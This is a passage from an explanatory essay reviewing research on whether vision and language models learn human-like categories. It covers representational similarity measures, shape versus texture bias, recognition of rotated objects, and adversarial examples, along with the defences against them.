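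They also found a problem with the calibration. The threshold for CKA depends mainly on the layers with the highest chance scores, which may not be the layers where the models agree best. If the highest chance score grows quickly with model size, subtracting it can remove a real trend. Shi and colleagues measured the rank correlation between CKA and model size in four families of language models, where a correlation of 1 means that CKA always rises with size.

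| Family of language models | Before calibration | After calibration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend persisted in Pythia, where the raw score grew about four times as fast as the threshold. When the researchers chose the layer in advance, at the middle or end of each model, calibration did not change the trend's direction in any of the four families. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question. The results for LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA are weak evidence on their own because each family had only three model sizes.

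Shi and colleagues also found that the trend can depend on how extreme values are handled. Huh and colleagues had trimmed extreme values from the representations and rescaled them before comparing the models. When Shi and colleagues rescaled without trimming, the CKA trend in the middle layers of the BLOOMZ models went from 0.70 to −1.00, and the trend in neighbour overlap went from 0.84 to −0.92. Neighbour overlap is the measure on which all these researchers had found convergence. If its trend can reverse because of a choice about extreme values, the claim that better models agree more needs testing under many more such choices.

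Neighbour overlap between vision and language models also depends on the number of pictures. Koepke and colleagues reported in 2026 that it collapses on much larger sets. Shi and colleagues also saw the median overlap fall, from 0.091 with 256 pictures to 0.0085 with 16,384, or fewer than one shared neighbour in a hundred. They attribute at least part of the fall to a change in what the test measures. The ten nearest neighbours among 256 pictures cover a broad region, which might include most of the animals, while among 16,384 pictures they cover only the closest matches.

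Chance overlap falls even faster than measured overlap as pictures are added. The measured overlap of 0.091 is only about 2.3 times the chance level for 256 pictures, while 0.0085 is about 14 times the chance level for 16,384. The models clearly have something in common, but a language model and a vision model seldom agree on which particular pictures are most alike. Agreement on broad groups is more relevant to the essay's claim, which is about dogs as a category rather than fine similarities between individual retrievers.

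### Untrained models that look alike

If models agree because they have all learned about the same world, training should make them more alike. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, found the opposite in language models. They gave 14 models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions, and compared the models' representations using CKA, a measure of similarity. The average CKA was 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between untrained versions of the same models with random weights.

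These are raw CKA scores, so they are probably inflated in the way Gröger and colleagues describe. But neighbour overlap, which is much less prone to this inflation, gave the same result, with scores of 0.435 for trained models and 0.592 for untrained ones.

Usama and Chang infer that much of the similarity between language models comes from their common design, and that training makes them less similar. A network with random weights still preserves much of the structure of its input, so two problems that share most of their words will probably produce similar activity in a network whether or not it has been trained. High similarity between two models that receive the same input is therefore poor evidence that they have learned the same concepts.

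The result is less damaging to the comparison between pictures and text. An untrained vision model and an untrained language model would receive completely different inputs, so their shared design is unlikely to make them group items the same way. If trained models do, the similarity is more likely to come from learning, though they could be learning what people photograph and write about, which is narrower than reality.

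Usama and Chang also compared problems that most of the models solved with problems that most of them failed. The trained models were more alike on the ones they failed, with a CKA of 0.897 against 0.830, and neighbour overlap was also higher on those problems. Mathematics was an exception, where the models were more alike on the easy problems. The researchers suggest that there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed have to do it similarly. Since models can resemble each other closely on questions they get wrong, resemblance alone doesn't show that they have found the structure of the world.

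### From other models to people

Even perfect agreement between models would leave open whether they agree with people. Suppose that the patterns of similarity in models A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and that model A's has a correlation of 0.5 with people's. The correlation between model B and people could then be anywhere in the range

0.9 × 0.5 ± √[(1 − 0.9²) × (1 − 0.5²)]

which runs from about 0.07 to 0.83. Two models can be close to each other while one of them is much closer to people than the other is.

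Comparing a vision model with a language model indirectly compares it with people, because people wrote the text the language model learned from. If both models put a retriever near the same things, the vision model is grouping pictures somewhat as people group things when they write. That is better evidence of human-like categories than agreement between two vision models, which may have learned the same quirks from the same photographs.

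As with the THINGS data, though, a match of this kind doesn't show which features a system uses. A caption may name the dog in a picture as a golden retriever, but it rarely includes how to recognise one. To test whether a vision model relies on the outline, a researcher has to change the picture, for instance by keeping the dog's outline and replacing its fur with elephant skin.

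## Which visual cues image classifiers rely on

A classifier can score well on photographs of an animal by detecting something that usually appears with it. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) documents this for cows. Recognition systems found and labelled cows correctly on Alpine pastures, but missed them or labelled them poorly in unusual places such as beaches. One of the poorly labelled pictures didn't get the label "cow" at all. Its labels were "no person" (0.97), "mammal" (0.96), and "water", "beach" and "two" (0.94 each).

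Grass is a shortcut here. Suppose that 95% of the cow photographs in a training set contain grass and only 5% of the others do. A classifier that detects grass and nothing else will be right 95% of the time, and its score on similar photographs will give no hint of the problem. Such a classifier fails the first step of the argument in *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*

The cow example comes from a study that also tested the problem more systematically, using pictures from twenty camera traps, which are cameras left in the wild and triggered by heat or movement. Each camera stays in one place, so its background hardly changes. If one camera photographs mostly coyotes, a classifier can do well on its pictures by recognising the bushes. Testing the classifier on pictures from a new location exposes this. The lighting also changes between locations, however, so reliance on the bushes may not explain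 every mistake.

*The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019) concluded that the best methods of the time could not handle new regions and new species. Researchers were still working on this problem in January 2026. *WildIng* (2026), for example, uses photographs from African savanna and the American southwest, and describes a model designed to recognise wildlife outside the region its training pictures came from.

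### A cat with elephant skin

Cropping out the background doesn't show which features of the animal a classifier uses. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested shape against texture in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. (CNNs, or convolutional neural networks, apply the same small detectors at every position in a picture.) They used style transfer, which adjusts a new picture until it has the contours of one picture and the surface texture of another. One result has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant.

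People see a cat in the altered image, but ResNet-50, a standard network, assigned probabilities of 63.9% to "Indian elephant", 26.4% to "indri", a kind of lemur, and 9.6% to "black swan". That left almost nothing for any breed of cat, though it had classified the original photograph as a tabby.

The researchers made 1,280 of these pictures, covering 16 categories. They used only objects and textures that all four networks in the test had classified correctly on their own, so a network couldn't fail merely because it didn't know one of the ingredients. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and clicked on a category. The measure, which researchers call shape bias, is

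shape share = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People had a shape share of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. The formula leaves out answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. There were many of these because some of the pictures were hard for everyone to recognise.

GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, is the network that Olah found easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet. On this test, it resembled people less than AlexNet did. At least among these early networks, greater capability didn't bring a preference for shape.

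The training task helps explain why. Two of the co-authors, Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge, had also built networks that processed only small patches of a picture and could not detect a whole outline. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, the correct label was among such a network's top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Training on ImageNet does little to make a network learn outlines if such small patches are this informative.

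Geirhos and his co-authors therefore converted every ImageNet photograph to the style of a randomly chosen painting, which made texture useless for predicting the label. The small-patch network scored only 10.0% on these pictures. A ResNet-50 trained on them reached 79.0%, and its shape share on the cue-conflict test rose from 22% to 81%. It also scored 82.6% on ordinary photographs without further training. The same network design could therefore learn to rely on shape, but texture had been good enough for classifying the original training pictures.

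### Larger models and image generators

Later models come much closer to people on the same test. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) describes one such model, ViT-22B, a very large vision transformer trained on about four billion images. A vision transformer divides a picture into patches and can combine information from any of them at every layer.

In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) got closer still with models that generate pictures from text. To classify a picture with Imagen or Stable Diffusion, they added random noise to it and had the model reconstruct it from the prompt "A bad photo of a dog", then with "cat" in place of "dog", and so on. They chose the category whose reconstruction best matched the original picture. With Parti, another type of generator, they could directly calculate how probable the picture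 was under each prompt.

Vision-language models, which give written answers to questions about pictures, have scored lower. The InstructBLIP result in the table comes from *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024).

| System | How it works | Shape share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imagen | Image generator | 99% |
| Stable Diffusion | Image generator | 93% |
| Parti | Image generator | 92% |
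| ViT-22B | Classifier | 87% |
| CLIP with one prompt | Matches pictures with text | 80% |
| InstructBLIP (Flan-T5-xl version) | Vision-language model | 68.2% |
| CLIP with 80 prompts | Matches pictures with text | 57% |

Model size alone doesn't explain these results. In the 2024 study, the largest vision-language models didn't have the highest shape shares, and OpenAI's GPT-4V had one of the lowest.

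The two results for CLIP come from the same network. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with a description of each category, and researchers can word that description one way or combine 80 wordings. Combining them cut the shape share by 23 percentage points but raised accuracy from 55% to 71% on 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches and silhouettes. A higher shape share therefore doesn't always go with better recognition, even when pictures have lost their original texture.

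A network can prefer shape just because it can't make out the texture, which is another reason for caution. The generators Imagen and Stable Diffusion learn by removing noise from pictures, and noise hides fine texture before it hides an outline. To investigate why these generators prefer shape, Jaini and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on noisy pictures. Its shape share rose from 21% to 57%, and it reached 78% when they added noise to the test pictures too. But with noise in both training and testing, accuracy on the 17 sets fell from 56% to 43%, and the network's mistakes matched people's slightly less well than before.

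### Removing one cue at a time

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) argues that the cue-conflict pictures made networks look more dependent on texture than they are. The elephant texture included some colour and small pieces of contour. It also covered both the cat and the background, so a network that adds up evidence from the whole picture received more evidence for "elephant" than for "cat". Human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

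Burgert and his co-authors removed cues instead. They made four altered versions of each of 800 ordinary photographs in 16 categories. For two of them, they cut the picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3 by 3 grid disrupts the overall shape, and a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up smaller parts such as a head. For the other two, they reduced texture with a smoothing filter that preserves edges, or removed colour by converting the picture to greyscale. Twenty people saw the pictures for a fifth of a second each and chose from a list of category names rather than icons.

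The scores below are accuracy on the altered pictures divided by accuracy on the originals, so 100% means that the change did no harm.

| Viewer | 3 by 3 shuffle | 6 by 6 shuffle | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
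| CLIP (vision transformer) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 kept four fifths of its accuracy on images with reduced texture but barely a quarter on images shuffled in smaller pieces. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape, meaning the contours of parts. A better training procedure made the same network's results much more like people's, and CLIP's results were the closest to people's among the 12 models tested.

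The two designs can disagree because cue conflict measures which cue prevails when two point to different categories, while removal measures how well a system performs without one of them. Suppose a network adds up evidence for each category, and a cat's outline contributes 2 points to "cat" while its fur contributes 3. If you remove either cue, "cat" still has points and no rival, so the network still answers correctly. But if you replace the fur with elephant skin, "elephant" beats "cat" by 3 points to 2. The cue-conflict test therefore gives this network a shape share of zero, even though the removal test shows that it doesn't need texture.

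A system that can identify an animal from its outline when the fur is missing has learned to use a cue that people use, but it still misidentifies the animal when a misleading texture outweighs the outline.

The new experiment also has weaknesses, some of which its authors acknowledge. The smoothing filter left about half of the measured texture in place at a nearly identical setting, so the result doesn't show what happens when texture disappears. Shuffling creates artificial edges between pieces, which could mislead a network for reasons unrelated to shape. The shuffles also resemble some of the alterations used in modern training, which may give newer models an advantage. People kept 96.5% of their accuracy after the 3 by 3 shuffle, so it probably leaves enough recognisable parts to identify an object without its overall outline.

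Part of the dispute is over what counts as texture. Geirhos and his co-authors used pictures of many small bottles side by side as a "bottle texture", but each bottle has a shape, so the other group might count part of this texture as local shape. The 2025 results are good evidence against a built-in preference for texture in convolutional networks, but the older networks still aren't human-like. After the finer shuffle, people lost about a quarter of their accuracy, while the basic ResNet-50 lost nearly three quarters.

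When Burgert and his co-authors trained the same type of network on other kinds of images, it relied more on colour for medical images and more on texture for aerial and satellite images. That makes sense if networks learn whichever cues help with their task, since a field and a housing estate differ more in texture than in outline.

### Inside a dog detector

All these experiments infer a network's features from its answers, but researchers can also examine the features directly. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) traced how InceptionV1 detects a dog's head.

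The network has two mirrored pathways, one for heads that face left and one for heads that face right. Each runs through three layers and combines simpler detectors for parts such as eyes, snout and fur. The pathways suppress each other at every step, so strong evidence for a left-facing head weakens the response for a right-facing one. Neurons in a later layer then respond to heads facing either way. Some of the intermediate neurons respond to a head joined to a neck, but only when the head is on the correct side.

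This network uses the positions of the eyes, fur and snout relative to each other, much as people would expect a dog detector to do. A simpler network could have looked for those parts in any arrangement. The researchers also tested a detector for dog heads in any pose by generating the image that activates it most, looking at the photographs that activate it, and showing it a computer model of a dog's head from different angles.

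The same network, InceptionV1, classified by shape in only 31.2% of its decisions on the cue-conflict test. A network can contain a good detector for dog heads and still give more weight to fur when the two indicate different classes. Researchers would have to disable or edit the head detectors to find out how much the final answer depends on them. Olah et al. planned to edit this circuit but had not yet reported results. They also note that some information about eyes and snouts reaches the later neurons without passing through the left and right pathways.

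Other neurons are harder to describe. One responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The network also builds a detector for cars alone, then spreads that information across neurons that mainly detect dogs. The researchers think this saves space, since the network seldom has to tell cars from dogs in the same part of a picture. A neuron that looks like a dog detector when tested only on dog photographs may therefore also detect something else.

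Some image classifiers have high-low frequency detectors, which respond when one side of a small region has fine detail and the other side is smooth. This helps them find the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. Few people would list this cue among the ways they recognise a dog, though it is easy to understand once explained. Some neuroscientists have suggested that brains may have similar detectors.

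It is also unclear how widely other networks share the dog circuit. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* treats the left-and-right method as common to many networks. But Olah and colleagues compare much simpler features across networks, namely curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors. They call this evidence anecdotal and point out that a detector for fur and a detector for a dog's body could respond to nearly the same photographs despite important differences between them.

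### Unusual poses

An odd viewing angle changes a dog's familiar outline but not its fur. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) described the largest networks as "quite robust" to such changes. One of them, SWAG, had learned from 3.6 billion Instagram images. The study included no human scores for comparison.

In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) rendered 3D models of 51 kinds of object, both upright and rotated, with no background. Viewers chose between two names for each picture, so guessing would be right half the time.

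| Viewer | Upright | Rotated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision-only networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |

SWAG was the best of the vision-only networks, but its accuracy still fell from 100% to 70.1% on the rotated pictures. The test was somewhat unfair to networks, because the researchers chose nearly half of these pictures from ones that another network, EfficientNet, had misclassified. On the rotated pictures that EfficientNet got right, the vision-only networks averaged 80.0%, while people were almost perfect.

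When people had only 40 milliseconds to look, they did about as badly as the networks but made different mistakes. All the networks mistook a rotated stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matches, but most people didn't. The networks easily recognized a jellyfish, since they could use the pattern on its surface, but people found it hard and might mistake its outline for a lampshade. The networks' errors were significantly more consistent with each other than with people's errors. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that people rely more on overall structure and networks more on details, though they base this on a few examples.

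Gemini nearly matched people with unlimited time. This is the most encouraging result here for the essay's first step because it shows that an artificial system can handle large changes in viewpoint. But nobody outside Google knows exactly which pictures Gemini was trained on, and they may have included far more objects from odd angles. All the models in this comparison date from 2024 or earlier, so the low scores are weak evidence of what vision-language models can do in 2026.

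Models that prefer shape can still struggle with rotation. Imagen had a shape share of 99%, but it and the other two generators were considerably worse than people at recognising rotated pictures. They also struggled to draw an upside-down dog on request. They may have learned what a dog's outline looks like upright but not how it changes when the picture is rotated.

Across all 17 sets of altered pictures, which include sketches, silhouettes, blurred photographs and rotated pictures, Imagen averaged 71% and Stable Diffusion 69%, both close to people's average. ViT-22B averaged 80%, better than people. However, the people saw each picture for only a fifth of a second, and the results for rotated objects show how much a longer look can help.

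How far the essay's first step holds therefore depends on the conditions. Good classifiers almost always label clear photographs in familiar settings correctly, but a classifier that relies on a shortcut can do so too. The best large models also pass harder tests with sketches, blurred pictures and, in Gemini's case, rotated objects. The evidence is weaker for unfamiliar surroundings. Gemini's test pictures had no background, so the test didn't measure whether it would recognise the same objects in an unexpected place, and wildlife researchers still consider a change of region an unsolved problem for classifiers.

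## What adversarial images show about learned categories

An adversarial image of a dog looks just like the original photograph to people, but a classifier that labelled the original correctly may label it a cat. Random noise of the same strength rarely changes the label, so an algorithm has to search for an alteration that does.

Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, whose pictures are 32 pixels wide and 32 pixels high. Each picture consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255, and the usual rule lets the algorithm raise or lower each number by at most 8. A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that it labels correctly after the algorithm has tried to fool it. Published figures are upper limits on robust accuracy, because a better search might fool the classifier on more pictures.

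Ordinary accuracy is almost no guide to robust accuracy. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports on a standard network that labelled 94.78% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly but had a robust accuracy of zero.

People recognise a dog by its ears, outline and coat, and these look the same after an adversarial change. A classifier that changes its answer must be using something else as well, or using those features in a way that people don't. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, distinguish between agreeing with people in most cases, which ordinary tests measure, and agreeing in all cases, which has to be tested by deliberately searching for disagreements.

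### Learning from labels that look wrong

One explanation is that adversarial images exploit flukes in how a network with millions of adjustable weights responds to pictures unlike any it has seen. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes instead that networks pick up features that do predict the category but that people can't see.

They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. Let y be +1 for a dog and −1 for anything else. The feature is useful if it tends to match the label:

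E[y × f(x)] > 0

where E means the average over all pictures. It is robust if it still matches the label, on average, after the worst permitted change δ to each picture:

E[min over δ of y × f(x + δ)] > 0

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

An invented example shows how a feature can predict well and still be this fragile. Suppose that each of the 3,072 numbers averages one step above normal in pictures of dogs and one step below normal in pictures of cats. Each number also varies independently by about 20 steps from picture to picture, so a single number is nearly useless for telling the animals apart. But the average of all 3,072 numbers varies by only 20/√3,072, or about 0.36 steps, so it identifies the animal about 99.7% of the time. If someone lowers every number in the dog pictures by two steps, which nobody would notice, the same average misidentifies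 about 99.7% of them as cats.

To find out whether real photographs contain features like this, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled:

1. They took an ordinary picture, say of a dog, and chose another category, say "cat".
2. They altered the picture slightly, until a standard network classified it as a cat.
3. They labelled the altered picture "cat", although people still saw a dog.
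4. They did this for the whole training set and trained a new network on the result.
5. They tested the new network on ordinary, unaltered pictures with the correct labels.

A person who had never seen a cat would learn nothing about cats from this training set. In one version, the researchers chose each picture's new category at random, and in the other they used a fixed swap, so that all dogs might be labelled "cat" and all cats "deer". The table shows accuracy on ordinary pictures for CIFAR-10 and for a reduced version of ImageNet.

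| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, fixed swap | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed swap has the lowest scores but is more convincing evidence. With random labels, the alteration might have added a faint trace of the features people use for cats, and Gabriel Goh found that a network could gain a little accuracy from such traces. With the fixed swap, the features people use always point to the wrong answer. A network that learned from them would call every ordinary dog a cat and score close to zero, so a score of 43.7% must come from something else in the pictures.

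Different networks seem to converge on much the same features, but these are features that people don't use. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on pictures altered to fool a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial images.

Hidden features don't explain every adversarial image. Preetum Nakkiran made some that fooled one network but not others, and networks trained on them did not learn to classify ordinary pictures, so these images may well be flukes.

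The hidden features in the experiment are much like the faint pixel statistic in the earlier example of three cues for one label. They predict "dog" in new photographs, so they are not just memorised noise. But the experiment doesn't test step 3 of the essay's argument, that nothing predicts membership better than the features people use. A hidden feature could identify most dogs correctly and still not improve the predictions of a system that can already see the ears and outline.

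### Real patterns or artefacts

A feature that helps a network predict labels may be useless for anything else. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* by training networks in four ways. One used labels, as Ilyas and colleagues had. The other three used no labels and trained networks to match two altered copies of the same picture, fill in missing patches, or remove added noise. The researchers then fitted a simple classifier to each network's representation to see how well the representation separated the categories.

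Researchers trained networks on pictures that contained mainly robust features or mainly non-robust ones. They divided each score by the score from the same kind of training on the original pictures, so a result of 1 would mean that nothing was lost. On CIFAR-10, robust features scored at least 0.791 with every kind of training, while non-robust features scored as low as 0.307. The gap had been small in the original experiments, which trained networks only with labels, at 0.854 for robust features and 0.823 for non-robust ones.

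Adversarial images made for one label-trained network likewise usually fooled label-trained networks of other designs, but rarely fooled networks trained in a different way. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning.

This is some of the best evidence that a learner that has to predict more than a label has a reason to prefer the outline, an idea that also supports the natural abstraction hypothesis. But non-robust features are still real, because they predict the labels of photographs the network has never seen, and step 3 is only about predicting labels.

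Li and colleagues also cast doubt on the other half of the 2019 work, in which Ilyas and colleagues reported that an ordinary network becomes fairly robust if it trains only on pictures that contain robust features. Li and colleagues found that networks trained with labels on such pictures were right at most about 19% of the time under a stronger attack. Training on such pictures therefore doesn't seem to be enough to make a network resist attacks.

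In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner connects the dispute with an old problem. Nelson Goodman pointed out that past observations support strange generalisations as well as sensible ones. Every emerald examined so far is green, but it is also "grue", which means green if examined before some future date and blue otherwise. Something besides the observations has to explain why people expect emeralds first examined after that date to be green. A similar problem arises when a network finds a predictive pattern that no person can see, because the pattern's success so far doesn't establish that it is a sound basis for prediction.

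Buckner argues that researchers need a theory of artefacts in deep learning to decide such cases. An artefact can predict well. A lens flare in a photograph reliably indicates a bright light nearby, but the camera produces it, and it carries no information about the object it appears to cover. A non-robust feature of dogs might be a real property of fur that human eyes are too coarse to detect, or it might be a product of how cameras and image files record fur. The Ilyas experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities. The difference matters because an artefact of cameras could disappear when cameras change, while a property of fur would remain useful to any system that could detect it.

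### Pictures that only the network recognises

Feather and colleagues call their altered pictures "model metamers". A network treats them much like real photographs, but people mostly can't recognise them. The result didn't depend on labels, since four networks trained without any also produced metamers that people could barely recognise. Texture didn't explain it either, since networks trained on pictures in the style of paintings did no better than ordinary ones. Speech-recognition networks likewise treated certain noises as spoken words, but listeners choosing from 793 words could rarely identify them.

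Other networks usually also struggled to recognise the metamers that people couldn't recognise. Feather and colleagues infer that each network ignores some differences between images that neither people nor other networks ignore. This is evidence against the idea that anything that learns from the world must develop these blind spots. It is also a reason for some optimism, because better training is more likely to remove a peculiarity of one network than a feature that is useful to all of them.

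These results are evidence against the most demanding reading of step 1, that a classifier agrees with people about every possible image. They don't count against step 3, because the best predictor of dogs only has to be right about pictures that can occur, and such noise almost never does.

### Training networks to resist

The most successful defence is adversarial training. At each stage of training, an algorithm makes adversarial images for the current network, which is then trained to label them correctly. Pixel patterns that the algorithm can easily reverse no longer help, so the network has to rely on features that remain after the changes.

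Adversarial training makes networks more like people in ways it doesn't directly require. Ilyas and colleagues note that the image changes that most affect robust networks tend to look meaningful to people. Feather and colleagues found that metamers from adversarially trained networks were easier for people to recognise, though still harder than natural pictures. Training with random changes of the same size did not have this benefit.

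However, more robust models didn't reliably produce more recognisable metamers. Across 26 vision models, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.73, but most of that came from the difference between models with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained models, it was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally robust, but one produced much more recognisable metamers. So a network can become less sensitive to changes that people ignore while remaining insensitive to changes that people notice.

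Fort and Lakshminarayanan tried to get human-like vision without adversarial training. Their classifier receives each picture at four resolutions, from 32 pixels wide down to 4, with random noise and small shifts in position, contrast and colour. They did this to imitate how human eyes constantly move and see most of a scene blurred. The classifier also combines predictions from several of its layers, because they had noticed that when an attack makes a network misclassify a dog as a car, the network's middle layers still mostly represent a dog.

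Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10, close to the best adversarially trained networks, and about 48% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. The changes that fooled the classifier also looked meaningful to people. According to *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, which uses this result as its main example from vision, the attack that turned an elephant into a dinosaur coloured it green and added spikes. Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed that if the attacks on a model typically look meaningful to people, the model will also be robust.

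Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, then tested the classifier with stronger attacks. They found that its random noise and its way of combining guesses had made it hard to find image changes that fooled it, although plenty existed. Robust accuracy fell from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. The 62% is lower than the published 72% because Zhang and colleagues trained their own versions with the released code, while the original paper also used larger models and longer training. They tested only 100 pictures from each dataset, but such large drops are unlikely to be due to chance. These figures come from a corrected version of their report, which fixed a bug that had allowed changes ten times too large.

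Some of the changes Zhang and colleagues found look meaningful, such as one that turns a cat into a dog, but others don't. A defender of the original proposal could therefore say that attacks on this classifier don't "typically" look meaningful. But nobody could know that before running the stronger attacks, so recognisable changes in a first test are weak evidence that a network's features are human-like. The multi-resolution design may still have made the classifier's features more human-like, but not enough to stop stronger attacks from finding changes that don't look meaningful.

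### How many images count as a cat

Salvatore and colleagues measured the disagreement in another way in March 2026. Starting from random noise, they adjusted pictures until a network was more than 90% confident that each one showed, say, a cat. They then measured how many independent ways these pictures varied, using a quantity called the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the amounts of variation in each independent direction, it is

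(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

For amounts of 4, 1 and 1, the ratio is 36/18 = 2, since one direction dominates. Three equal amounts would give 3.

Ordinary photographs in a CIFAR-10 category have a ratio of about 10, out of a possible 3,072. The pictures that a standard network confidently assigned to a category looked like noise and had a ratio of about 3,060. CLIP had the same problem with full-sized pictures. Its ratio was above 135,000, out of a possible 150,528, and was no lower for "a photo of a bedroom" than for a string of random letters.

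The comparison probably exaggerates the difference from people. If invisible noise is added to a photograph of a cat, people will still call it a cat, whatever the noise, so the full set of pictures they would call cats varies in far more than ten ways. The network's pictures also began as random noise and stopped changing once the network was confident, so they kept much of the noise's variety. It is still remarkable that a small adjustment could turn almost any sample of noise into an image that the network confidently classified as a cat.

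More robust networks had lower ratios. The lowest averages among the 18 networks were about 250, and a few of the pictures from the best networks were recognisable. One network, with robust accuracy of 71.07%, had recognisable dogs, horses and deer, with ratios between 80 and 140. Another had recognisable dogs and horses, with ratios of about 300. In most other cases, the pictures looked like noise. This is the most direct evidence here that a network can acquire something like the human category of a dog, though only with special training and only for some animals.

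These results are recent, but the CIFAR-10 networks date from 2024 or earlier. Results from those networks and from CLIP don't establish how the large vision-language models of 2025 and 2026 would perform. Fort and Lakshminarayanan made adversarial images that also fooled earlier commercial models of that type, such as GPT-4. Salvatore and his co-authors wrote in 2026 that neural networks were still far less robust than human vision.

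### When people are fooled too

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) asked whether greater scale would close the gap. They trained networks of many sizes on up to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 pictures, measured how robustness improved, and used the trend to choose efficient settings for larger networks. The best of these reached a robust accuracy of 73.71%, a record at the time.

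From the trend, the researchers also predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfect training images. To see why, they looked at the 2,629 adversarial images, out of 10,000, that fooled their best network. Three members of the team tried to classify these images and were right about 64% of the time on average. If people classified all the other 7,371 correctly, their accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%.

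The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid because neither human participants nor GPT-4 could reliably find the labelled object in them. In 39% of these, most participants gave the same wrong answer as the network. In those cases, an algorithm designed to fool the network had turned the image into a picture of something else while staying within the usual limit on changes. Removing the invalid images raised the network's accuracy to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy to 96.46%.

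The match between the two 90% figures is less informative than it seems. The algorithm searched for changes that would fool the network, not the three people, so 90.46% doesn't measure human robustness. All three people also belonged to the research team, and the pictures are so small that even unaltered ones can be hard to make out. The shared mistakes are better evidence of convergence, because a network that relied on patterns people can't see would be very unlikely to be fooled so often by pictures that also look wrong to them.

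Even if networks are improving towards human performance on this test, Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching it through scale alone would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors available at the time. They expect better training methods to be necessary.

Other experiments confirm that networks can find small image changes that affect what people see. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) reports that changes designed with robust networks strongly and precisely altered which object people saw, while those designed with ordinary networks didn't. A "wormhole" is a short path through the space of possible images, from a picture of one thing to a picture that people take for something quite different.

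The effect of ordinary adversarial images on people is weaker and more controversial. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) found that changes people might dismiss as a flaw in the image can still influence their judgements. In 2019, *Humans can decipher adversarial images* claimed that people can anticipate which labels machines will give to adversarial images, including patterns like television static. A year later, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputed this. It found that people were mostly making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, with only a few labels to choose from. When the experiments controlled for this, people's agreement with the networks fell to near chance.

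People may therefore be slightly sensitive to some of the features that ordinary networks use, but the overlap is clearest with networks that adversarial training has already pushed towards human-like features.

### The effect on steps 1 and 3

Step 1 requires a system to pick out dogs robustly, and no network here does so if adversarial images are included. But the right standard for those images is what people see in the altered picture. If an altered picture of a horse now looks like a dog to people, a classifier that still answers "horse" matches the original label but disagrees with them. Judged by what people see, the best network does somewhat better than its robust accuracy suggests.

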